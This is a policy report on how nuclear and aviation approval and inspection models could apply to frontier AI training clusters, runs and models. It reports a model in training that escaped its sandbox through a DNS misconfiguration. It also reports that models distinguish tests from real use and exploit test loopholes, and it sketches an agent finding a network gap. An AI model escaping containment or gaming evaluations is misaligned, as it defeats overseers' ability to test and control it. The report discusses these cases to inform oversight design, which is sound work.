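# Design Review and Regulatory Inspection of Frontier AI Training Infrastructure

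## What would be reviewed and inspected, and by whom

In a design review, a regulator examines a plan before anyone builds, starts or uses the thing planned. In an inspection, a public official with a legal power of access checks that an operator does what the law or its licence requires. Nuclear and aviation regulators do both. They approve a reactor or a type of aircraft in advance, then inspect the company that operates it for as long as it operates. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and the heads of some AI companies have proposed similar treatment for frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and for the computing infrastructure used to train them.

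Frontier AI training infrastructure is the training cluster, a large set of AI chips joined by fast networks, in one building or across several sites. A training run is one planned use of a cluster to produce or change a model. The deployment pipeline is the steps and systems that put a trained model into use, first by the developer's own staff and then by outside customers. A regulator could attach a requirement to the cluster, the run, a step in the pipeline or the company itself, and a different party may control each one.

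### From an empty site to a public release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so theft is a risk from early in training, long before there is a product.

The company that owns the chips, the cloud operator that keeps them running and the developer that decides what they compute can be three separate companies, so a regulator with a question about a training run may find that the company renting out the chips cannot answer it. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)*, from the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), describes sites where the power, building, machines and cables each have a different owner. A technology company may own everything, rent an empty building and install its own machines, or rent computing that another company owns and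 runs. Even Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity that includes roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Business Standard's *Why Google's SpaceX deal signals the rise of the AI compute landlord*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has commitments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, as well as an agreement for SpaceX capacity that it can largely cancel. The figures come from a confidential filing that Reuters reported and that Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) summarises.

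Before a cluster holds any dangerous model, its builders determine how hard a later theft or escape will be by choosing the locks, the network layout and the division of administrator rights. Later changes can be difficult. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI tightened security in research environments already in use, which took substantial engineering and delayed its research.

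Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Researchers and lawmakers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The developer chooses the data, the code and when to stop, while a cloud operator may supply the machines. Capabilities that nobody planned can appear during the run. By this stage the weights are also worth stealing. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strong AI legislation, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government already takes weights from US companies.

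Pre-training gives a base model broad knowledge, which the developer then refines, and much of the recent gain in capability comes from this later work. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks, rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. When the tasks involve writing and running code or using other software tools, the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal with little human guidance. Developers therefore confine it to a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to anything outside. The characteristic accident at this stage is an agent escaping its sandbox. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses,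 and that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A month earlier, the company had itself decided to put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, and it announced that decision itself.

Developers test models between rounds of training and again before release, mainly for dangerous capabilities, which several developers have specified in writing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds each for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm and must have adequate safeguards before deployment; one at the "Critical" threshold could open new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish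 tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testers may miss a dangerous capability. Testing can also lead to security incidents. The July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face began inside an internal evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes.

Once a model has passed the developer's tests, the company usually uses it internally before releasing it to customers, a stage called internal deployment. Employees may give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI acknowledges that risk rises with that access. The developer alone decides whether to deploy a model internally, and outsiders know less about this stage than about any other. This matters greatly for the choice of regulatory tool because a licence for public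 release would not cover internal deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, gives unsanctioned internal use as an example of the non-compliance its own scheme would face.

At public release, the developer builds the model into a product and offers it through a website, through an interface for other companies' software, or as weights that anyone may download. Release adds misuse by customers to the hazards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers can neither robustly prevent the misuse of a deployed model nor easily stop its capabilities from spreading. Developers also continue to fine-tune models after release, so the version customers use may differ from the one that was tested.

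These steps do not always happen in order. Developers alternate between training and testing, and internal use can overlap with both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that the standard lifecycle stages were designed for systems with fairly distinct development, validation and deployment, and that agents blur those boundaries. Companies still separate the stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group may take part in these reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A public regulator would therefore find checkpoints already in place, with the company deciding whether a model passes each one.

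### Four visitors to one cluster

Review, audit and inspection differ in when the checking happens, what the checker looks at and, most of all, what gives the checker the right to look. Writers on AI policy often use the three terms interchangeably.

- Approval, which may take the form of a licence or permit, is a regulator's decision without which an activity may not lawfully begin or continue. A design review usually comes before it, but a regulator can review a plan and hold no power to refuse it.
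- An audit is a check against stated criteria by an outside body, often a private one that the audited company pays.
- Evaluation is the testing of a model to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave. Developers, private organisations and government bodies all do it.
- Supervision is continuous oversight of one company by officials who hold standing rights to information, as in banking.

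Suppose a developer rents a building full of chips from a cloud operator and is halfway through a reinforcement-learning run there. The first inspector to arrive is a building inspector from the local authority, which reviewed the drawings before construction. She checks the wiring, fire exits and cooling plant against a building code, and can keep the building closed if they fail. Her certificate is valid whatever the chips compute, so she has no reason to ask about the training run.

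The cloud operator hires a security auditor, whose access rests on that contract. The auditor compares door records, administrator accounts and software updates with a published security standard, then writes a report or issues a certificate that the operator can show to customers. The auditor can withhold the certificate but cannot stop the training run. People have long worried about auditors being paid by the companies they audit. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, recalls in the commentary *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky securities got top grades.

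Model evaluators may never enter the building. Most outside evaluators have tested models through external interfaces shortly before deployment, but GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* objects that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern models internally. Embedded assessors, a newer type of evaluator, work inside the company for weeks or months under an agreement with it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offers its assessors access to intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, depending on what each evaluation needs. The agreement also limits the assessors' access. Under one such agreement, OpenAI selects the staff whom the assessors may question and can withhold information on security or commercial grounds, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent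 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

A resident inspector, a role taken from nuclear power, would be a public official posted permanently at the site. The inspector would hold a copy of the approved plan for the run and check the run against it, including whether the cluster still has no route to the internet and whether the developer has added tools that the plan did not mention. The inspector could read the logs and question engineers without the company's consent, and report a breach to an agency able to suspend the approval. A supervisor would be less tied to one site and would also examine the developer's other clusters, its internal use of the model and its plans for the next one. Resident inspectors could report to such a supervisor, but either role could exist without the other.

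An agent could find a gap in the network on a morning when the other three visitors all leave satisfied, because the wiring is sound, the certificate is in date, and the evaluator tested last month's version of the model. Whether a resident inspector would do better depends on what she could measure and understand, not just on her legal powers. The nearest US federal counterpart to her agency is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British equivalent, and had no permanent leader in November 2026. The same report notes that government staff crash-test cars themselves and publish the results, whereas for AI the government has relied on companies' voluntary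 cooperation.

### From licences to inspectors

The idea of requiring approval entered AI policy in 2023 with support from the industry it would regulate. *Certified Safe* counts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the idea's public supporters, based on their statements to the Senate that year. Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote that such regulation would need a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to ensure compliance, for which licensing was one option. They left open whether a licence should cover development as well as deployment, and they warned of overregulation in the same passage.

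*Certified Safe* turned the option into a procedure, based mainly on the US certification of aircraft types. A developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above a large computing threshold. The regulator would monitor the training, during which it and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and the experiments to show that the model met them. Only a model that passed could go on sale. At the time, the only US federal measures were reporting duties in an executive order, with a threshold so high that no existing model reached it.

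In the meantime, AI companies mostly regulated themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They describe most risk management in the field as voluntary and say a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn some practices into law.

The accidents of 2026 shifted attention from prior approval to on-site inspection. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, after which *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) described "the loudest calls yet" for the US government to step in. Amodei responded by offering outside evaluators desks and access badges. Later that month, the White House and six technology companies reached a voluntary accord that provides for internal and external auditors (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).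 Approval returned to the debate when Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a legislative framework that would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems, though she had not introduced it as a bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). By early December, members of Congress were circulating several proposals, including continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but had no consensus on which could become law.

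Opponents object to different things. Lorica would by default use existing law, sector by sector, but he considers security requirements for training environments the least controversial proposal. His doubts about testing models before developers use them internally are practical ones about who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* focuses more on the regulator. It argues that there is no clear agency to judge whether companies keep their commitments and no threshold for failure, and warns that an administration could use such loosely defined power against companies whose models it dislikes.

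Approval may not be workable for frontier AI, because it is unclear what a regulator would be approving. An aviation regulator approves a type of aircraft, and the manufacturer then builds many to that design. An AI developer, by contrast, changes a model throughout training and after release, on machines that may belong to someone else.

Building inspectors and security auditors have written codes to enforce. An official who assesses whether a training run is safe also needs criteria, and so far many of those criteria come from the AI companies' own frameworks.

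In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This documentation would ideally be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The company calls this an aspiration and concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

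## How nuclear and aviation regulators approve designs and inspect operators

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Both agencies judge a design against published criteria, engineering codes and a list of failures it must survive. Congress created the NRC in 1975 because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, as Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* recounts.

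### From design criteria to an operating licence

A reactor application starts from the general design criteria, which date from 1971 and are still an appendix to the NRC's licensing rules. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, an applicant for a construction permit must submit a preliminary design with its principal design criteria and its design bases, which are the specific functions and values the equipment has to meet. The current text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, includes criteria on natural hazards, fire, control instruments and the barriers that contain radioactive material.

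Most of the criteria are general. Criterion 35, for example, calls for a system that can supply abundant cooling to the reactor core after a leak, even if one component fails. A separate regulation, section 50.46 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46), sets numerical limits for ordinary water-cooled reactors. In the applicant's accident calculation, the metal tubes around the fuel may not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and oxidation may not consume more than 17 per cent of the tube wall. A reviewer can compare the applicant's results with those limits.

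The NRC relies on engineering societies' codes for pipes, valves, welds and much else. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a set of proposed rules from July 2026, explains that a code becomes legally binding once the agency incorporates it into its regulations. An applicant may propose an alternative but must show either that it provides an acceptable level of quality and safety or that following the code would cause hardship without a compensating gain.

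The applicant then analyses the accidents that the plant must withstand, called design basis events, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe or the sudden ejection of a control rod. For each one, the applicant calculates how the plant would respond, usually with pessimistic assumptions. When it calculates a large release of radioactive material, for instance, it may rely only on equipment that the NRC classes as safety-related. Rarer events fall outside the design basis, though the NRC has separate rules for some of them, such as the loss of all alternating-current power.

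Operators also use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of equipment failures and human errors would lead to an accident. Its main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of fuel-damaging accidents per reactor per year. The estimate depends on failure rates for thousands of parts, and operators know many of these rates from decades of running similar plants.

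Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) outlines two ways a company can obtain its licence. Under Part 50, the older two-step route, the NRC grants a construction permit based on the preliminary design and later an operating licence based on the final one. The company therefore spends most of its money before it knows whether it may operate. Part 52 offers a combined licence for construction and operation, but the company must pass an agreed list of inspections and tests before it loads fuel.

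Part 52 also lets a manufacturer get a standard design certified before anyone has chosen a site. The NRC writes the certified design into its regulations. For General Electric-Hitachi's advanced boiling water reactor, CustomsMobile's *Design Certification Rule for the U.S. Advanced Boiling Water Reactor* incorporates a design document with two tiers of information. Tier 1 is more binding, and builders have generally needed an exemption to depart from it.

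That stability also makes designs harder to change. The builders of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had to request approval during construction for Tier 1 changes that the NRC later thought may not have mattered to safety, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### Changes that need no new approval

Plants also change after they open, as operators replace worn parts, rewrite procedures and try out new equipment. Under 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may make many of these changes without the NRC's prior approval. The operator compares each proposed change with the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and its accident analyses and which the operator must keep up to date.

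The operator needs a licence amendment first if the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits contained in the licence. It also needs one if the change meets any of eight criteria, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, sets out. They cover changes that would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, or in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions;
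- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction;
- make possible an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result, from any already analysed;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from the calculation methods used in the safety analysis.

The same test applies to experiments that the safety report does not describe. Whenever the operator decides that it needs no amendment, it must record why, keep the record and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The operator makes the initial judgement, so the NRC may learn of a change only afterwards.

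Suppose an operator wants to replace the analogue controllers on two emergency pumps with digital ones. The plant has two pumps in case one fails, but if both controllers run the same program, a single software fault could stop both. If the safety report does not cover that possibility, the operator would need approval. Operators found such cases hard to judge, and in 2018 the NRC issued guidance allowing some digital replacements under 50.59 when an operator can show that a software failure is sufficiently unlikely.

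The rule can also fail for ordinary machinery. Southern California Edison installed redesigned steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011 and treated most of the redesign as a change it could make itself. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and engineers found that tubes had been vibrating against one another and wearing thin. The plant never reopened. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2014 that agency inspectors had missed opportunities to question Edison's evaluation.

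The NRC gave the rule its present form in 1999, after operators had applied the earlier criteria inconsistently. Its July 2026 proposal would loosen the rule in two ways. Operators could use their probabilistic risk assessments to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment failure was minimal. They could also switch to new calculation methods without approval if the NRC had already approved their process for checking that a method is credible. The agency would then spend less time on each computer model and more on how the operator tests its models. The NRC says no generic process would suit every reactor technology, so it would have to approve a tailored one for each method.

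AI developers change their models so often that, without some rule of this kind, a regulator would face a new application every few weeks. But most of the eight criteria compare a change with a number or an analysis in the safety report. "More than a minimal increase" in accident frequency means little if nobody has estimated that frequency. The criterion on new types of accident would be easier to adapt because it requires only a list of the hazards already analysed. If a developer had analysed an agent inside a sealed sandbox, connecting the agent to the company's internal network would clearly require a new review.

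### Inspectors at the plant

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. According to the agency, they visit the control room, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the problems it recorded. They also come in at night and at weekends, and plant employees can take safety concerns to them. Inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, and the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant staff. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the programme began as a trial in 1974, expanded faster after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and reached every operating site by 1981.

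Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit for subjects such as radiation protection, security and emergency planning. The agency concentrates inspections where the potential risks are greater, as NRC's *Module 7* explains. It then grades what inspectors find by colour. For findings about reactor equipment, the colour depends mainly on how much the problem raised the estimated core damage frequency:

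| Colour of finding | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The operator corrects a green finding through its own repair programme. More serious findings bring extra inspections, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down if its performance becomes unacceptable. Security and emergency planning have separate scales because core damage estimates are a poor measure of them.

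Inspectors catch problems that operators miss, but they also miss some themselves. An NRC employee told Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, "We have found stuff the plants did not find," and added that some of it was significant for safety. But in March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors while the damage developed. An NRC task force found that both the agency and the operator had failed to follow up properly on similar leaks at other reactors.

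### Aircraft, and checks by the maker's own staff

The FAA approves an aircraft in stages. A type certificate covers the design, and a production certificate covers the factory and the quality system that ensures each aircraft matches that design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers.

An applicant for a type certificate first agrees with the FAA on which regulations the design must meet and how the applicant will show compliance through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. If the design has a feature that the regulations did not foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it. On a large airliner, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of failures that could cause one must be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance defines as roughly once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer that modifies an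 aircraft can apply to amend the aircraft's type certificate. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and the 737 MAX entered service 50 years later under an amendment to the same certificate.

The FAA delegates some of these checks to private people and companies, as US law allows. Large manufacturers run units of their own employees who may find, on the FAA's behalf, that a design complies. These employees know the aircraft, and the FAA could hardly hire enough specialists to replace them, but the company whose work they approve also pays their salaries.

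Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, false readings from a single sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the horizontal tail about four times as far as in the original design. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of this change, but key certification engineers said they were unaware of it.

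The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reached a similar conclusion in October 2019. Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as one complete function, and the FAA received information about it in fragments, through separate groups. The FAA knew little about MCAS and had limited involvement in approving it, so it could not independently judge whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, about 1,500 people overseen by fewer than 50 FAA staff.

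Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and correct it quickly. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the company's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Investigators for the House transportation committee learned that a Boeing test pilot had once needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew of that test and did not report it to the agency.

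Just Security describes the case as regulatory capture that permitted self-certification. The investigations support the narrower conclusion that delegation became dangerous once the FAA no longer understood what it had delegated. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable to Boeing, concluding in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective, though it recommended improvements. Later that year, Congress kept delegation but tightened it. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems, the FAA approves the individuals who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for pressuring them.

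Design approval also doesn't ensure that each copy is assembled correctly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and capped production. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates itself, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing them in alternate weeks.

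### Reactors with little operating history

The NRC wrote Parts 50 and 52 largely for big reactors cooled by ordinary water. Many new designs use other coolants, such as molten salt or gas, and nobody has operated a commercial fleet of these designs. The NRC acknowledges that they often lack large experimental databases when their makers first apply for a licence.

Under 10 CFR 50.43(e), a company applying for approval of a reactor design must demonstrate each new safety feature by analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these. It must also have enough data to check its computer models across normal operation and the specified accidents. NuScale, which designs small water-cooled reactors, tested its cooling system on an electrically heated, one-third-scale model. The regulation also allows a company to build a prototype. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may then restrict where the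 prototype stands and how it runs, or require extra safety features, until the tests are complete.

Companies can also build a test reactor first. In December 2023 the NRC allowed Kairos Power to build Hermes, a low-power reactor cooled by molten salt, as a step towards commercial plants. The NRC may reject an application that lacks enough evidence, as it did in January 2022 when Oklo, another reactor company, provided too little information about possible accidents and about which components mattered to safety.

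The NRC has since added another way to apply, Part 53, which it finalised in March 2026. It is open to any type of reactor and lets designers use risk analysis to determine many safety requirements. NRC officials expect it to keep reviews to 18 months or less and possibly to halve application costs, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). However, a risk analysis of a new design still needs failure rates that operators of older designs learned from experience.

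An NRC rule from October 2026 addresses the shortage of data by letting applicants reuse test results from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments are sponsoring. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, as ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* explains. Opponents told the NRC that the data might be classified and that the departments accept different levels of risk, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The agency replied that it would still review each application independently. When senators asked the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, in May how the agency would check the data's validity, he did not answer directly, FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reported.

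### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

These changes are part of a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations that President Trump ordered in May 2025 through Executive Order 14300. The order limits decisions on new reactors to 18 months and on licence renewals to 12, and enforces these deadlines by limiting the fees the agency may recover (POWER, *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*, 2026). At the signing, the head of Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, complained that permitting wasted time on "silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

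The July 2026 proposal is more than 550 pages long. Besides changing 50.59, it would let applicants deviate from the general design criteria without an exemption, start some construction before they have a permit, and renew operating licences for 40 years instead of 20, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Nieh said in July that he hoped to bring a final version to the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027.

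A final NRC rule published in November sets deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, and applies to proceedings announced from 3 December (National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)). Another rule limits the NRC's independent committee of reactor-safety experts to reviews the law requires and to novel or noteworthy safety issues. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

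NRC officials have proposed cutting inspection as well. Their plan, set out in an internal document that Nilsen saw, would reduce annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, with the deepest cut, 56 per cent, in emergency preparedness. Resident inspectors would stay. The commissioners were still considering the plan in March 2026. Separately, the NRC has staged mock commando attacks since 1991 to test plants' security, but it has decided that plants will run their own after 2028. According to Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, the NRC told critics that it will continue independent oversight of the drills.

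Supporters say many of the old requirements took effort without improving safety. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning now yield few findings because operators have good practices. Supporters can also cite faster reviews. In September the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after 14 months instead of the 36 estimated earlier, according to *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a Freedom Bunker opinion article that favours the reforms.

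Critics worry most about the NRC's independence and expertise. The White House budget office can now review the agency's safety rules, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Nilsen that the president's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the proposed cuts with conditions in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when regulators let the plant's operator inspect itself and serious problems went uncorrected. Freedom Bunker quotes figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, showing that the NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks".

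Most people the GAO consulted were not worried about safety or delays, but the GAO said it was too soon to assess whether the new efficiency measures had made up for the lost staff. A shorter review shows that the NRC can decide faster, but it may take years of running the reactor to learn whether the NRC missed anything. Groom's argument has a similar weakness, since few findings could mean that operators behave well, that inspectors deter them from behaving badly, or that inspectors miss problems.

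### The conditions for design approval

Design approval and inspection work in the nuclear and aviation industries because five conditions largely hold. The failures at San Onofre, Davis-Besse and Boeing each occurred where at least one of these conditions did not hold.

- A stable design. The machine in service has to stay close enough to the one that the regulator reviewed for the original analysis to remain valid. Both 50.59 and amended type certificates allow for change, but they measure it from a fixed and documented starting point.
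- Known failure modes. Engineers can list the accidents that a water-cooled reactor must survive because they have studied such reactors for decades. New types of reactor meet this condition only partly, which is why the NRC may ask for scale models or restrict a prototype.
- Measurable limits. A fuel tube either stays below 2,200°F in the calculation or exceeds it. Even where the limit is a probability, the regulator and the company can argue about the same number.
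- Agreed codes. These spare the regulator from deciding afresh what makes a good weld. Britain's nuclear regulator prescribes less and expects operators to argue their own case for safety, though operators there also draw on established engineering codes.
- Inspectors able to judge. They need legal access, independence from the company and enough technical knowledge to disagree with its engineers. NRC resident inspectors pass a qualification examination and take refresher training every three years on the type of reactor they oversee. With MCAS, the FAA had all the legal authority it needed to examine the system, but too few of its engineers knew how the system had changed.

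## What a regulator would approve: the building, the cluster, the training run, the model or the company

A reactor's design determines much of its hazard, including how much fuel the core holds, how much heat the core gives off and what happens if a pipe breaks. The operator then runs the plant within limits derived from the design. The design of a training cluster limits how many operations it can perform in a day and little else. The same cluster could spend a month running weather forecasts or training a model that can break into computer networks, without any change to its design.

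Where a nuclear regulator approves a reactor design, an AI regulator could approve the building, the cluster of chips inside it, a particular training run, the finished model, or the company that makes it. At least one of these options is awkward when a cluster handles hundreds of small runs, when one run spans several sites or clouds rented from different firms, when a developer puts an approved model through more reinforcement learning, or when a company uses a model only internally.

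A law also needs a trigger, the measurable fact that brings someone under the rules, and the trigger can differ from what the regulator approves. For example, a legislature could cover every company that spends above a certain sum and require those companies to get approval for each large training run.

### The building

A reviewer of the building would examine the site plans, grid connection, cooling plant, backup generators and fences to assess the risk of fire, the demand for water and electricity, and part of the protection against intruders.

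Most political interest in data centres concerns those local effects. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that US voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November 2026, and the data-centre bills it describes deal with emissions, water and electricity costs. One bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also concerns the models. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release. A site would count as an AI data centre if its owner used it to develop or operate AI models at scale, or if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplied at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or used liquid cooling.

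The bill treats connected sites as one data centre only if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them. A developer that rented space from three unrelated cloud firms would therefore be using three data centres, even if the sites were connected. A building permit also doesn't cover what happens after the data centre opens, whether that is a hundred small runs, further training of an approved model or purely internal use. The main advantage of a building permit is that the regulator can ask for better security before construction starts.

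### The cluster

For the cluster, the applicant would submit the number and type of chips, a network map, a list of administrators and their powers, and a description of the systems for storing model weights. Four safety features depend heavily on these design choices.

- Physical and network security. During a run the weights sit in the chips' memory, and the developer regularly saves copies, called checkpoints, to storage. The design determines who can enter the rooms, who can read the storage and how quickly data can leave. A narrow outgoing connection could make copying the weights slow enough for someone to notice.
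- Isolation of test environments. Designers can put agents under test on separate machines with no route to the internet, so that containment does not depend on software settings. In the September escape from OpenAI's sandbox, the fault was in a setting. The disadvantage is that a developer cannot easily train an agent to use the live internet on a machine that has no connection to it.
- Logging. A cluster can send its records to a separate system that neither the model nor the engineers running the job can alter. If the designers leave this out, an investigator may later have to rely on records that the people or agents under investigation could have changed.
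- Means to stop a run. Staff can cancel the job, cut the network or cut the power. Since developers keep checkpoints, a stop need not destroy weeks of work. The design determines who can order one and how fast it takes effect, but shutting down the cluster does nothing about weights that someone has already copied elsewhere.

The network is especially relevant because frontier training needs very fast links between chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that encrypted links could show which chips a developer has joined together, or limit how many can be joined. The paper presents this as a research direction with unsolved problems, including the variety of network layouts in use.

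Cluster approval works best for a cluster that handles hundreds of small runs, since one review of the locks, network and logs covers them all. It works less well for a run across several sites, where the least secure site may hold a full copy of the weights. If the cluster is rented, the cloud operator can account for physical security and cabling, but the customer controls much of the software. When a model is trained further or used internally, cluster approval helps secure its surroundings, but nobody has assessed the model itself.

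### Power and compute thresholds compared

A regulator that wants to review only the largest projects could set its threshold by a site's power, a cluster's speed or a training run's total compute. The rough arithmetic below shows how much these measures differ.

Frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s or similar chips, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so the larger example has 100,000. The smaller one is a site at the 20-megawatt limit in the moratorium bill. The target of 10^26 FLOP comes from another bill in the U.S. Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which uses that figure to define a frontier model.

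The other two inputs are assumptions. The first is that each chip does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of the H100's rated peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The second is that each chip requires 1.4 kilowatts, about twice what the chip itself draws, to allow for the rest of the server, the network and cooling.

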